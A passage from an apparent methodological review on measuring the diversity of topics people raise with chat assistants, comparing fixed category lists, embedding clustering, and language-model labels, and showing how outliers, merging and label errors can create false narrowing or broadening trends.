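The WildChat result for the most active users is particularly uncertain. The researchers did not sample WildChat separately for each activity level, so this group was small, and a real change in a small group may not be statistically significant. Comparing only users who started with a similar mix of domains would help separate the effect of the people from that of the dataset. As it stands, the reversal doesn't show that either product narrows or broadens what people ask about.

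### Comparisons that a shared list allows

Even so, Copilot and WildChat would have been harder to compare if each had had its own categories. OpenAI's list has made similar comparisons possible. *ShareChat* (2025) applies the list's seven groups to conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses them to compare Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI's global data, and finds less practical guidance and more writing and self-expression in Australia.

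In a study with the same title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the 24 categories to histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donated histories are especially useful for studying narrowing because they track individuals over time. OpenAI's public statistics can't show whether any one person's range of topics has changed, because they only give shares for whole populations, calculated from 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy.

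Two studies that use the same topic list can still measure different things. OpenAI labels each message by what the user wants at that moment. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation one label based on its first five exchanges, to save money. If someone asks for a lasagne recipe and, ten exchanges later, asks for it in Polish, their study would count the whole conversation as cooking, while OpenAI would count the later request as translation if it sampled that message.

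### Changes inside a category

A fixed list can't detect changes within one of its categories. Suppose a programmer asks for web page code in all 20 conversations in an early window. A year later, another 20 cover ten kinds of work, two conversations on each. The programmer now has the assistant write web pages, tests, backup scripts and database queries, and translate code into another programming language. The assistant also compares testing tools, helps choose a library, works out why a program is slow, looks up an error message and summarizes an unfamiliar program.

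All 40 conversations fall under "programming and scripting" on the Copilot domain list and "computer programming" on OpenAI's list. On the Copilot intent list, the early conversations are all text generation. The later ones would plausibly include 8 of text generation, 4 of information gathering and 2 each of translation, analysis, lookup and summarization.

| List | Effective number, early | Effective number, late | Change in entropy, nats |
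|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Copilot domains | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 OpenAI categories | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 Copilot intents | 1 | 5 | +1.609 |
| Kinds of programming work | 1 | 10 | +2.303 |

The same problem can hide narrowing. If the order of the windows were reversed, the programmer would have gone from ten kinds of work to one, and both the domain list and OpenAI's list would still show no change.

### Uneven categories

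Lists also divide some subjects more finely than others. Six of the 30 Copilot domains are technical: computers and electronics, programming, data analysis, machine learning, engineering, and mathematics. Health has one domain, which covers physical, mental and animal health. A data scientist with five conversations each about programming, data analysis, machine learning and mathematics therefore has 4 effective topics, while a parent with five each about a child's asthma, their own diabetes, a grandmother's depression and a dog's arthritis has 1.

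The unevenness can also create a false trend. If a user switches from the data scientist's questions to the parent's, their effective number of topics falls from 4 to 1 without any obvious loss of variety. The fall would probably disappear with OpenAI's seven groups, because the technical questions would all count as Technical Help and the medical ones as Practical Guidance.

A list of capabilities can show a broader range when the product changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that the multimedia share of ChatGPT messages rose from 2% to just over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a spike when new image tools arrived. By August 2026 it was 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If a gardener who used to ask only for advice now divides conversations evenly between advice and pictures of flower beds, their number of effective topics rises from 1 to 2, even though their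 only subject is still the garden.

A chat history can also appear to narrow when the user takes a subject to another product. Technical Help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages over the same year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this may be because programming was moving to specialized coding tools outside ChatGPT.

### New uses and the "other" category

Uses that the list's writers did not foresee tend to end up in "other", which can make broadening look like narrowing. Suppose someone's 20 conversations are divided evenly among five listed topics. Later, they have 20 conversations with four in each of three listed topics and two in each of four topics that aren't on the list. Their effective number of topics has risen from 5 to 6.6. But if the classifier puts all eight conversations on unlisted topics into "other", the measured number falls from 5 to 3.8.

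Researchers often treat a small "other" category as a sign that a list fits well. Wan and colleagues, for example, found that their draft lists covered more than 99.5% of conversations. "Other" was also rare in Hicke and Tomlinson's study, at 2.1% of conversations among low-activity Copilot users and 0.7% among low-activity WildChat users. But they instructed the model to choose "other" only if a conversation "absolutely does not fit" elsewhere. Many new uses will therefore go into the nearest existing category, where they are even harder to notice than in "other".

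Roy Chowdhury and Garimella looked for uses that a fixed list hides by grouping the conversations from each country without a prepared list. They found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, health and wellness in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, all of which OpenAI's list had placed in generic categories. Health and translation have their own labels among that list's 24 categories, so the problem is partly that results are reported in broader groups. Religion has no label of its own, although the Copilot list has a domain for religion and philosophy. A person who asked about history and then began to ask about religion too might therefore gain a topic on the Copilot list but not on OpenAI's.

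### When subjects and intents disagree

A list of subjects and a list of intents can show opposite trends for the same person. A novelist might at first use the assistant only for a book, asking it to write scenes, summarize chapters, analyze the plot and translate dialogue. A year later, with the book finished, the novelist might use it only to look up facts about cars, food, sport, law, travel and health. If the conversations in each period are spread evenly across these tasks or subjects, the effective number of domains on the Copilot lists rises from 1 to 6, while the effective number of intents falls from 4 to 1.

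Both trends are real, but only the first concerns the range of subjects. A study of whether people still use the assistant in different ways would need the second. OpenAI's list mixes subjects with ways of using the assistant, so its result would depend on which of the novelist's requests had their own categories. It would show narrowing, because the earlier requests would fall into several writing categories, while most of the later questions would count as "specific information".

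In the Copilot study, the numbers of distinct intents and distinct domains both fell, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the wording of one list. But the two counts aren't independent evidence, because the same model labeled the same conversations for both, and both would tend to fall if people had fewer conversations in their last quarter than in their first.

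## Topics found by clustering embeddings

Clustering can find topics that the writers of a fixed list did not foresee. A program converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups conversations with similar embeddings, and each group, or cluster, becomes a topic. The researcher does not have to write the topics but still controls how many there are, and the topics also depend on whose conversations are in the dataset.

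### From text to topics

The researcher first chooses which text to embed. A user's first message is the simplest option, but it may be too short to show a subject. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, clustered 14,238 survey answers about families' biggest challenges. About a third of the answers had five words or fewer. When they added the survey question to each answer before embedding it, topic coherence, a measure of how often a topic's main words occur together, rose from 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. A chat message such as "make it shorter" also doesn't show its subject, which is in the messages before it.

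Embedding the whole conversation supplies that context, but much of the text is then the assistant's, and common embedding models cut off long texts. A third option is to embed a summary written by a language model. Anthropic does this in Clio, its system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked 200 of Clio's summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests. If a user's conversations become longer and more mixed over time, these omissions could look like narrowing.

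The embedding model turns each text into hundreds of numbers, such as 384 with the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or 768 with the model in Clio. Distances become less informative with so many dimensions, so researchers often reduce them to about five with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP finds each text's nearest neighbours and arranges the texts in fewer dimensions so that these neighbours stay close. The researcher sets the number of neighbours, often 15. A higher number preserves more of the overall layout but less fine detail. Clio clusters the full embeddings and uses UMAP only to draw a map.

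The next step is to group the texts. With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, which directly sets how fine-grained the topics are. The algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions instead and needs no preset number of clusters. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) describes its steps. For each text, HDBSCAN finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, which is short in dense regions. If two texts are closer together than the larger of their neighbour distances, it uses that larger value as the distance between them, which moves texts in sparse regions away from the rest. It then links all the texts into a tree with the smallest total length and cuts the links from longest to shortest.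 As the tree breaks up, HDBSCAN drops pieces below a minimum cluster size and keeps the groups that survive over the widest range of densities. Texts outside these groups are outliers and have no topic.

The researcher sets m and the minimum cluster size, and a higher minimum gives fewer, broader topics. In *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues, 2026), which used archived web pages, raising the minimum from 500 pages to 3,000 reduced the number of topics from about 2,300 to about 600 with each of three embedding models. Requesting a particular number of topics may have no effect, because the software can merge clusters to reach that number but can't split them. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of 270,926 Reddit texts, used a minimum cluster size of 541 and requested every number of topics from 10 to 15. Five of the six requests produced the same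 5 topics.

The number of topics also depends on the clustering algorithm. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) compared k-means and HDBSCAN on the same abstracts. K-means worked best with 6 clusters, while HDBSCAN found 3 or 4, depending on the embedding model. Someone who used all the topics equally would have 6 effective topics under k-means and 3 or 4 under HDBSCAN.

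Finally, each cluster gets a name, either from words that are common in it and rare elsewhere or from a language model given examples from the cluster. Names don't affect entropy unless the researcher uses them to merge clusters.

### BERTopic, Clio and LDA

BERTopic, a widely used software package, combines these steps, usually with UMAP and HDBSCAN. Karnam and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's short descriptions of each ChatGPT conversation's main topic. This gave 99 clusters, which two of the researchers grouped by hand into 40 topics. Participants' Shannon diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, or from 2.7 to 5.5 effective topics if the logarithms are natural. All periods shared one set of topics, so a change in the clusters can't explain the rise. However, the labels were only 70% accurate in a check of 50 conversations.

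Clio clusters embeddings with k-means. The number of clusters depends on the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands. Claude names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside. It then proposes broader topics, assigns each cluster to one of them, and repeats this until a few dozen remain at the top. *Urania* (2025), a system with formal privacy guarantees, follows the same design and groups about 4,000 narrow topics into roughly 70 broad ones.

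When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% of them in the right broad category. Real conversations are probably harder to sort. The researchers describe them as a continuum rather than separate groups, so some borders between clusters are bound to be arbitrary.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method, finds topics from word counts. It treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each text as a mixture of topics, and estimates both from which words tend to occur together. The researcher chooses the number of topics. LDA ignores word order and has no built-in information that "doctor" and "physician" mean the same thing.

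Mixtures can give a different entropy from single labels. Suppose someone has five conversations entirely about travel and five that are 60% about travel and 40% about health. BERTopic normally assigns each text one topic, so all ten would count as travel and the effective number of topics would be 1. With mixtures, travel gets 80% and health 20%, so the effective number is 1.65. But mixtures can also overstate variety. If LDA has 50 topics and assigns 90% of every conversation to travel but spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, the effective number is 2.0 for someone who only asks about travel. BERTopic can also produce mixtures, and Ricaldi and colleagues used this option because a web page can cover several subjects.

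### Why common subjects get more clusters

Clusters follow the population. Subjects that many people ask about split into narrow topics, while rare subjects end up together in broad ones.

K-means can divide a common topic more finely than a rare one because it minimizes the sum of squared distances between texts and their cluster centres. If a cluster of n texts consists of two equal groups a distance d apart, splitting it lowers the sum by nd²/4. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 conversations about programming, in two equal groups 1 unit apart, and 100 about gardening, in two equal groups 3 units apart. Splitting programming lowers the sum by 2,500, while splitting gardening lowers it by 225. If only one more cluster is available, splitting programming therefore reduces the sum more, even though the gardening groups are three times as far apart.

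HDBSCAN has a similar bias because its minimum cluster size is a number of texts. With a minimum of 50, the 10,000 programming conversations could form up to 200 clusters, but a subject with 40 conversations can't form one. Ricaldi and colleagues had to correct such splitting by hand. They merged 13 of their 85 clusters into a single topic because all 13 were about torrents, a way of sharing files. The merged topic was the most common in the data, with about 16% of pages.

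Two people with equally varied interests can therefore get very different entropies. Say one person has 20 conversations divided evenly among web pages, databases, statistics scripts and phone apps, and another has 20 divided evenly among pottery, beekeeping, violin repair and orchids. In a dataset full of programmers, the first person may have 4 effective topics and the second only 1, because all of the second person's conversations fall into one "hobbies" cluster. If the researcher added a thousand potters' histories, pottery might get its own cluster, and the second person's effective number would rise to 1.75 even though their conversations hadn't changed. As with an uneven fixed list, someone who moves from programming to crafts would appear to narrow.

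To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters with too few users, so a person's most unusual interests may disappear altogether.

### Clusters that are not subjects

Texts can also have similar embeddings because they share a language, format or tone. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, Clio put a WildChat user's multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England in a cluster of multiple-choice questions on history and politics. The next level up grouped multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the top level was academic and educational work. At the middle level, a student who switches from multiple-choice questions on history to ones on chemistry stays in the same topic.

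In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), the first of 29 topics in a public collection of chats was "Gaming and user-assistant interaction", which mixes a subject with a feature of the chats. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) found that names of companies and ministries dominated some clusters. The embedding model can also cause texts to be grouped by something other than subject. In *TopicImpact* (2025), a study of customer feedback, a model tuned to detect sentiment split topics such as price into a positive and a negative cluster.

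Clusters that partly reflect language or phrasing can create false trends. Suppose a user asks about the same four subjects throughout, first in English and later in Polish. If the dataset is mostly English, the early conversations may fall into four clusters and the later ones into a single Polish cluster, so the effective number of topics drops from 4 to 1. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that users' phrasing tends to settle within a few sessions, so clusters based partly on phrasing could also show early narrowing even if the subjects keep changing.

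Summaries remove some of this influence. Clio's instructions call for a summary in English without proper nouns, whatever the language of the conversation. But without proper nouns, plans for trips to Peru and Japan may end up with the same summary. The clusters also depend on whether Clio summarizes the overall topic, the task or the user's prompting style, and only summaries of the overall topic give clusters of subjects.

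### Conversations that fit no cluster

HDBSCAN often labels a large share of texts as outliers. The share was 17–32% in *TopicImpact* and 38% (6,435 of 17,053 quotations) in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots. The second study's share was this high even though it chose its settings from 360 combinations using a score that penalized outliers.

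Researchers can drop outliers, count them as one topic, count each as its own topic or move each to the nearest cluster. Suppose a user has 100 conversations, of which 60 are spread evenly over 6 clusters and 40 are outliers. Dropping the outliers gives 6.0 effective topics. Counting them as one topic gives 5.7, with a share of 0.1 for each cluster and 0.4 for the outliers. Counting each outlier as its own topic, with a share of 0.01, gives 25.1.

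The choice also affects trends. The table adds a later window in which 90 conversations are spread evenly over the same 6 clusters and only 10 are outliers.

| Treatment of outliers | Effective topics, 40 outliers | Effective topics, 10 outliers | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6.0 | 6.0 | None |
| Count them as one topic | 5.7 | 6.9 | Broadening |
| Count each as its own topic | 25.1 | 8.7 | Narrowing |
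| Move them to the nearest cluster, if that is the same cluster for all | 4.5 | 5.9 | Broadening |

A user's share of outliers can fall even if the user hasn't changed. If other people start asking about the same unusual subjects, those subjects become dense enough to form clusters or join existing ones. But outliers can also be real explorations of new subjects, and dropping those hides the variety that the study is meant to measure.

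*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of 20,040 posts on a social network for AI agents, reports 70.6 effective topics, but this figure leaves out the 64.6% of posts that were outliers. Counting all the outliers as one topic would lower the figure to 8.6, and counting each as its own topic would raise it to about 3,900. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) instead moved every outlier (39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts) to the nearest topic. This keeps all the data, but it gives a text that resembles nothing else the same weight as a typical member of the topic.

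No way of handling outliers is right for every purpose, but researchers should at least report the share of outliers in each window, because a trend in entropy that coincides with a trend in that share may come from the clustering.

### One clustering for all periods, or one for each

To compare periods, a researcher can cluster the conversations from all periods together or cluster each period separately. Entropy doesn't require the same topics in every period, because it depends only on the topics' shares. But separate clusterings can divide subjects more finely in one period than in another, which puts the entropy values on different scales.

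A growing dataset can make a user's topics appear to broaden when they haven't. Suppose a study has 2,000 conversations in its first year and 8,000 in its second, and clusters each year's conversations separately using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 50. One user has two conversations on each of the same ten subjects every year. Each subject makes up 1.5% of the whole dataset, or 30 conversations in the first year and 120 in the second. In the first year, each subject is too small to form its own cluster, so the ten might form two clusters of five related subjects. In the second year, all ten can have their own clusters. The user's effective number of topics would rise from 2 to 10 without any change in what they ask about.

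Setting the minimum cluster size as a share of the dataset helps. At 0.6%, it would be 12 conversations in the first year and 48 in the second, and all ten subjects could form clusters in both. This is only a partial solution, because other settings, such as UMAP's 15 neighbours, stay fixed as the dataset grows. With k-means, users may appear to narrow if k stays fixed while the population takes up new subjects, because each cluster then covers more subjects, and they may appear to broaden if k grows with the dataset.

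In *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025) show that the same text can gain a topic merely because the dataset grows. They clustered 102 French news articles about a disputed research centre in 20 monthly steps, each time adding the new articles and reclustering the whole set. On average over nine embedding models, 80% of the articles that were outliers at some point later joined a topic, though the figure was 100% for two models and 68% for another. The collection is tiny and covers a single controversy, so the percentage may not apply to chats. Still, a user's first questions about a subject could be outliers merely because few others had asked about it yet.

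Clustering all periods together keeps the scale constant and makes positions comparable across periods. Separate UMAP runs don't allow this comparison because their axes have no fixed direction or scale. Kong and colleagues, for instance, plotted their machine conversations in one projection fitted to all stages of three runs.

However, pooling gives more weight to periods with more conversations. If 80% of the conversations come from the last year, that year's common subjects will be split most finely, and users who take up those subjects will appear to broaden. To reduce this bias, a researcher can build the clusters from equal-sized samples of each period and then assign the remaining conversations to them. Limiting how many conversations each user contributes would also keep a few heavy users from shaping the clusters used to measure everyone.

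### How much clusters change from run to run

UMAP and k-means both involve random steps, so two runs with the same settings can give different clusters. Researchers compare the runs with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on the share of text pairs that both runs group together or both separate, corrected for chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

*BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) ran BERTopic ten times on the same social media posts, changing only the random seed that determines UMAP's random steps. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. The number of topics varied only from 42 to 48 and the share of outliers from 36.8% to 39.8%, so runs with similar totals can still group the posts quite differently. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an ARI of about 0.72 for standard methods, though it promotes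 an alternative to them.

Other studies found closer agreement between models. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), three BERTopic runs on 12,747 posts had an ARI of 0.87 with the number of topics fixed at 50. In the same comparison, LDA scored 0.14 and a method that used a language model scored 0.53. *How Does Science Education Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* (2026) compared models that had different settings but all had 11 topics, and found nearly identical topics with small differences at the boundaries. But about a third of the papers were outliers, and leaving out the hardest texts probably makes agreement easier.

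Settings and embedding models can affect the results as much as chance does. For *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections of texts, varying the settings. In one set of runs on the larger collection, the number of sentences without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. Only 9% of the research articles Compton sampled mentioned the minimum cluster size. When Ricaldi and colleagues compared three embedding models at the lowest minimum cluster size they tested, the number of topics barely differed (2,272 to 2,392), but the number of outliers ranged from 1.02 million to 1.38 million. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the share of survey answers that received a topic ranged from 59.4% to 72.7%, depending on the embedding model and how the text was prepared.

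Broad patterns seem to survive changes in the clustering setup better than exact boundaries do. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) mapped language models' outputs and found that the main regions remained under a different embedding model. But an individual user's entropy can depend on a single boundary. Suppose a user divides conversations evenly between tax and pensions in an early window, and between tax and contract law in a later one. If a clustering run separates all three subjects, the effective number of topics is 2 in both windows. If it merges tax with pensions, the number rises from 1 to 2, and if it merges tax with contract law, the number falls from 2 to 1. Averaging over many users would cancel some of this error, but not if many of them had made similar shifts between subjects.

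Fixing the random seed makes a result easier to repeat but no less arbitrary. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) clustered students' chats with one fixed seed and the default settings, then refined the clusters by hand, so it can't show whether another seed would have led to different topics. In tests for *ibUMAP* (2026), one version of UMAP that runs on graphics processors gave a different result in one of five runs, even though the seed was the same.

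A better remedy is to combine many runs into a consensus. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) did this for clusters of research papers, using a network method instead of embeddings. The average ARI between single runs was 0.43–0.76, depending on the data, while the average between consensus clusterings was 0.76–0.94. But a consensus doesn't remove the effect of the researcher's other choices. The ARI between topics based on titles and abstracts and topics based on keywords was only 0.12.

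Agreement between runs does not prove that the topics are right. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on 50 artificial collections of texts with known topics, running it 50 times on each with different random seeds. The runs generally agreed with one another more closely than they matched the true topics.

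## Topic labels written by a language model

A language model can also read each conversation and name its topic in its own words. These labels can cover subjects that nobody foresaw, and the label of one conversation doesn't depend on how many other people asked about the same thing. But models rarely use the same name for a subject every time, so the researcher has to merge the names before counting them, and this merging determines how specific the topics are.

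### Synonyms and merging

Suppose a person has 24 conversations in an early window, 12 about errors in Python programs and 12 about what to cook. The model labels six of the Python conversations "Python debugging" and the other six "fixing Python code". It labels six of the cooking conversations "meal planning" and the other six "dinner ideas". The person has 4 effective topics if the labels are left as they are, and 2 if the synonyms are merged.

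By the chain rule, the entropy of the labels equals the entropy of the topics plus the average entropy of the wording within each topic. In this example, 1.386 = 0.693 + 0.693, so half of the measured entropy comes from the model's wording rather than the person's interests. If the wording becomes more uniform over time, the person's interests will seem to narrow. This could happen if the model labels conversations in date order and has access to its earlier labels. Labelling them in random order would spread the effect over all windows.

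The researcher also has to decide how far to merge labels. Suppose the same person later has 24 conversations, eight each about Python errors, database queries and web page layout, and the model now uses one label for each topic.

| Merging | Effective topics, early | Effective topics, late | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Narrowing |
| Synonyms only | 2 | 3 | Broadening |
| Related subjects too (programming, cooking) | 2 | 1 | Narrowing |

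Researchers often let a language model decide which topic labels to merge, and the examples in its instructions can affect how far it merges. *TopicGPT* (2023), an early system of this kind, asks the model to merge only paraphrases and near duplicates. One of its examples follows that rule and merges "Employer Taxes" with "Employment Tax Reporting". Another merges "Digital Literacy" with "Telecommunications" under "Technology", although these are different subjects.

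In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) had a model write one to three labels for each of their texts about climate change, which included questions from WildChat. Starting with the most common label, a program found the labels with the most similar embeddings, and a model merged those that meant the same or differed only in how specific they were. The researchers repeated this until no more labels merged, which left 1.58–6.73% of the original labels.

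Across this range, merging would reduce 10,000 labels to as few as 158 or as many as 673, a difference of 1.45 nats in maximum entropy. Liu and colleagues repeated the merging with different models and settings, then combined the results by hand into 25 topics, so people set the final granularity.

Without such a step, the topics may stay too narrow. *TopicMerge* (2026) found that its model tended toward fine-grained topics, and left controlling their breadth to future work. The results improved substantially when the researchers merged topics using the texts' known categories instead of the model's decisions.

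Merging topics in pairs can also make them too broad. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) instructs a model to compare two topics at a time and either merge them or keep them apart. If a system then combines all the topics linked by these decisions, "Python debugging" could be merged with "computer repair" through "fixing code" and "software problems", although few people would call them the same topic.

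### The InVivoGPT study

Karnam and colleagues' study of donated ChatGPT histories combines free-text labels with clustering and merging by hand. The researchers recruited the 300 participants in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France through Prolific, a research recruitment platform. The participants used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their histories from OpenAI, then donated them. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The trend analysis covers January 2023 to October 2025, because too few participants were active outside those months.

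The most common of the study's 40 topics were health (10.1% of conversations), finance (9.4%), role play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). Shannon diversity rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Karnam and colleagues conclude that people came to use ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes, and suggest that this may reflect growing trust and reliance.

The way they found participants may have favoured this result. They recruited people who said they used ChatGPT and collected the data from July 2025, so people who had lost interest and left before then are missing.

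The hand-made topics may also have contributed. Conversations that used GPT-4o were 52% less likely than those that used GPT-3.5 to be about programming, 33% more likely to be about health and 19% more likely to be about mental health. The list has one topic for programming but separate topics for health and mental health. Someone who replaces questions about two kinds of programming with questions about sleep and anxiety could therefore go from one topic to two.

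### Missing details in the InVivoGPT paper

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, the length of the windows or any correction for the number of conversations. Anyone repeating the analysis could look for these settings in the public code repository it links to.

The effective number of topics doubled if calculated with natural logarithms, but rose by only about 60%, from 2.0 to 3.2, if calculated with base-two logarithms. Some researchers use "Shannon diversity" to mean the effective number itself, but that reading is implausible here because a value of 1.0 would mean that participants had only one topic each.

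The window and the missing correction matter more, because they could mean there was no broadening at all. The chart's time axis is marked in months, which suggests monthly windows. If so, many windows probably held few conversations, since the average participant had about 19 per 30 days. Entropy in such small windows rises with the number of conversations even if the person's interests stay the same. Someone who always picks at random from the same ten equally likely topics has an average entropy of 0.96 nats in a month with 3 conversations and 1.71 in a month with 9. The difference is about the size of the reported rise. The paper doesn't show how the number of conversations per participant changed from month to month, so more frequent use could explain some or all of the result.

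The 70% accuracy figure for the labels is also imprecise. It comes from only 50 conversations, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The two researchers who labelled the conversations agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.71), and a third researcher settled their disagreements, so some of the 15 errors may have been borderline cases.

### Random label errors

If errors are completely random, their effect on entropy is easy to calculate. Suppose that there are K topics and that a share e of conversations, chosen at random, get a label drawn at random from all K. A conversation can end up under topic i in two ways. Either it belongs there and keeps its label, which contributes (1 − e)pᵢ to the topic's share, or it gets a random label that happens to be i, which contributes e/K. The observed share is therefore

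qᵢ = (1 − e)pᵢ + e/K.

With K = 40 and e = 0.3, about 29% of labels are wrong, because a random label is right one time in 40. This is close to the error rate in the InVivoGPT check. If a person divides conversations evenly among 10 topics, each of the 10 has an observed share of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3/40 = 0.0775, and each of the other 30 has 0.0075. The entropy is 3.083 nats, or 21.8 effective topics. If the person later divides conversations evenly between only 2 topics, each has an observed share of 0.3575, and each of the other 38 still has 0.0075. The entropy falls to 2.130 nats, or 8.4 effective topics.

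The true number fell by a factor of 5, from 10 to 2, but the measured number fell by a factor of only 2.6, from 21.8 to 8.4. Random errors inflate both values, and they inflate the lower one by a larger factor. A study with noisy labels can therefore miss real narrowing, especially with few participants.

A constant rate of random labeling error can reverse the direction of a trend when people use their topics unequally, but not when they use them equally. For example, if someone goes from two equally used topics to one topic with 86% of conversations and ten with 1.4% each, the true effective number of topics rises slightly, from 2.00 to 2.07. If the error rate is the same before and after, the measured number falls from 8.4 to 7.9.

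The formula gives expected shares, and observed shares come close to them only in very long windows. A window with 20 conversations can't have 21.8 effective topics, however bad the labels are. Short windows may be one reason the formula doesn't fit the InVivoGPT results. With e = 0.3, even a participant with a single topic would have an entropy of 1.68 nats in a long window, but the reported diversity in May 2024 was about 1.0. Either the windows were too short for many stray labels to appear, or the errors were not spread evenly over the 40 topics.

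Real errors are rarely spread evenly, and some kinds lower entropy. Suppose a person discusses ten topics equally often, including writing, and the model labels a random 30% of their conversations as writing because the person asked for a piece of text. The measured number of topics then falls from 10 to 7.7.

Wildlife records show how much wrong labels can inflate measured diversity. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 species labels from camera stations in Kenya. The effective number of species was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. The overall error rate can't predict such a gap, because the effect depends on which labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that labelling cattle as a lion may add a rare species that isn't there, while confusing two common species may change little. In a chat history,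 labels that wrongly add rare topics would likewise inflate the measured range of topics most.

### Errors that change over time

A changing error rate can create a trend by itself. The table uses the same formula with 40 topics and assumes that people use their true topics equally often.

| True effective topics | Measured with e = 0.1 | Measured with e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
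| 5 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 21.8 |

If a person keeps using five topics while the error rate falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the measured number of topics drops from 14.8 to 8.0, and their range seems to have shrunk by almost half. A rising error rate can also hide real narrowing. If the person goes from ten topics to five while the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the measured number increases slightly, from 14.2 to 14.8.

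A new labelling model is an obvious cause of such changes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, warns that new versions may judge differently, which would make measurements inconsistent over time. A study that labels each year's conversations with the newest model can therefore show a trend that comes from the models rather than the conversations. Researchers can prevent this by labelling every window with the same model version and prompt, and relabelling the old conversations if the model changes. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, so a change of labelling model can't explain their result.

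Conversations can also become harder to label. In the InVivoGPT data, the share of conversations in which participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after GPT-4o's release, and Karnam and colleagues found that these conversations became longer. A long conversation that moves from back pain to office chairs to tax deductions has no single correct label. If the model picks one of the three unpredictably, labeling errors will become more common as conversations get longer.

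Checking this requires separate accuracy figures for early and late conversations, which the paper doesn't give. Its sample would also have been too small. With 25 conversations from each period and accuracy around 70%, the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

### The choice of model and prompt

Even when a study uses one model throughout, another model or prompt might have led to a different conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies and formulated 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Comparing a topic's share in early and late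 chats is the same kind of test.

The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using several prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels in statistical significance or direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. Depending on the model, 4–16% of the real differences appeared statistically significant in the opposite direction.

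The models' labels produced false differences in 26–33% of the cases where human labels showed none. Completely random labels did so in only 8% of these cases, though they missed 93% of the real differences. The models' errors therefore did not behave like random noise. High accuracy helped but did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

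Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. General features of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for. Changing a prompt's wording can change a result, but no style of prompt reliably prevents wrong conclusions.

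These percentages don't apply directly to topic entropy, because Baumann and colleagues tested the shares of single labels. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are also now well behind the best. Their definition of a wrong conclusion is strict, because a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as wrong even if the estimate barely changes. Error rates were highest near the threshold, at close to 70%, but wrong conclusions were still common far from it.

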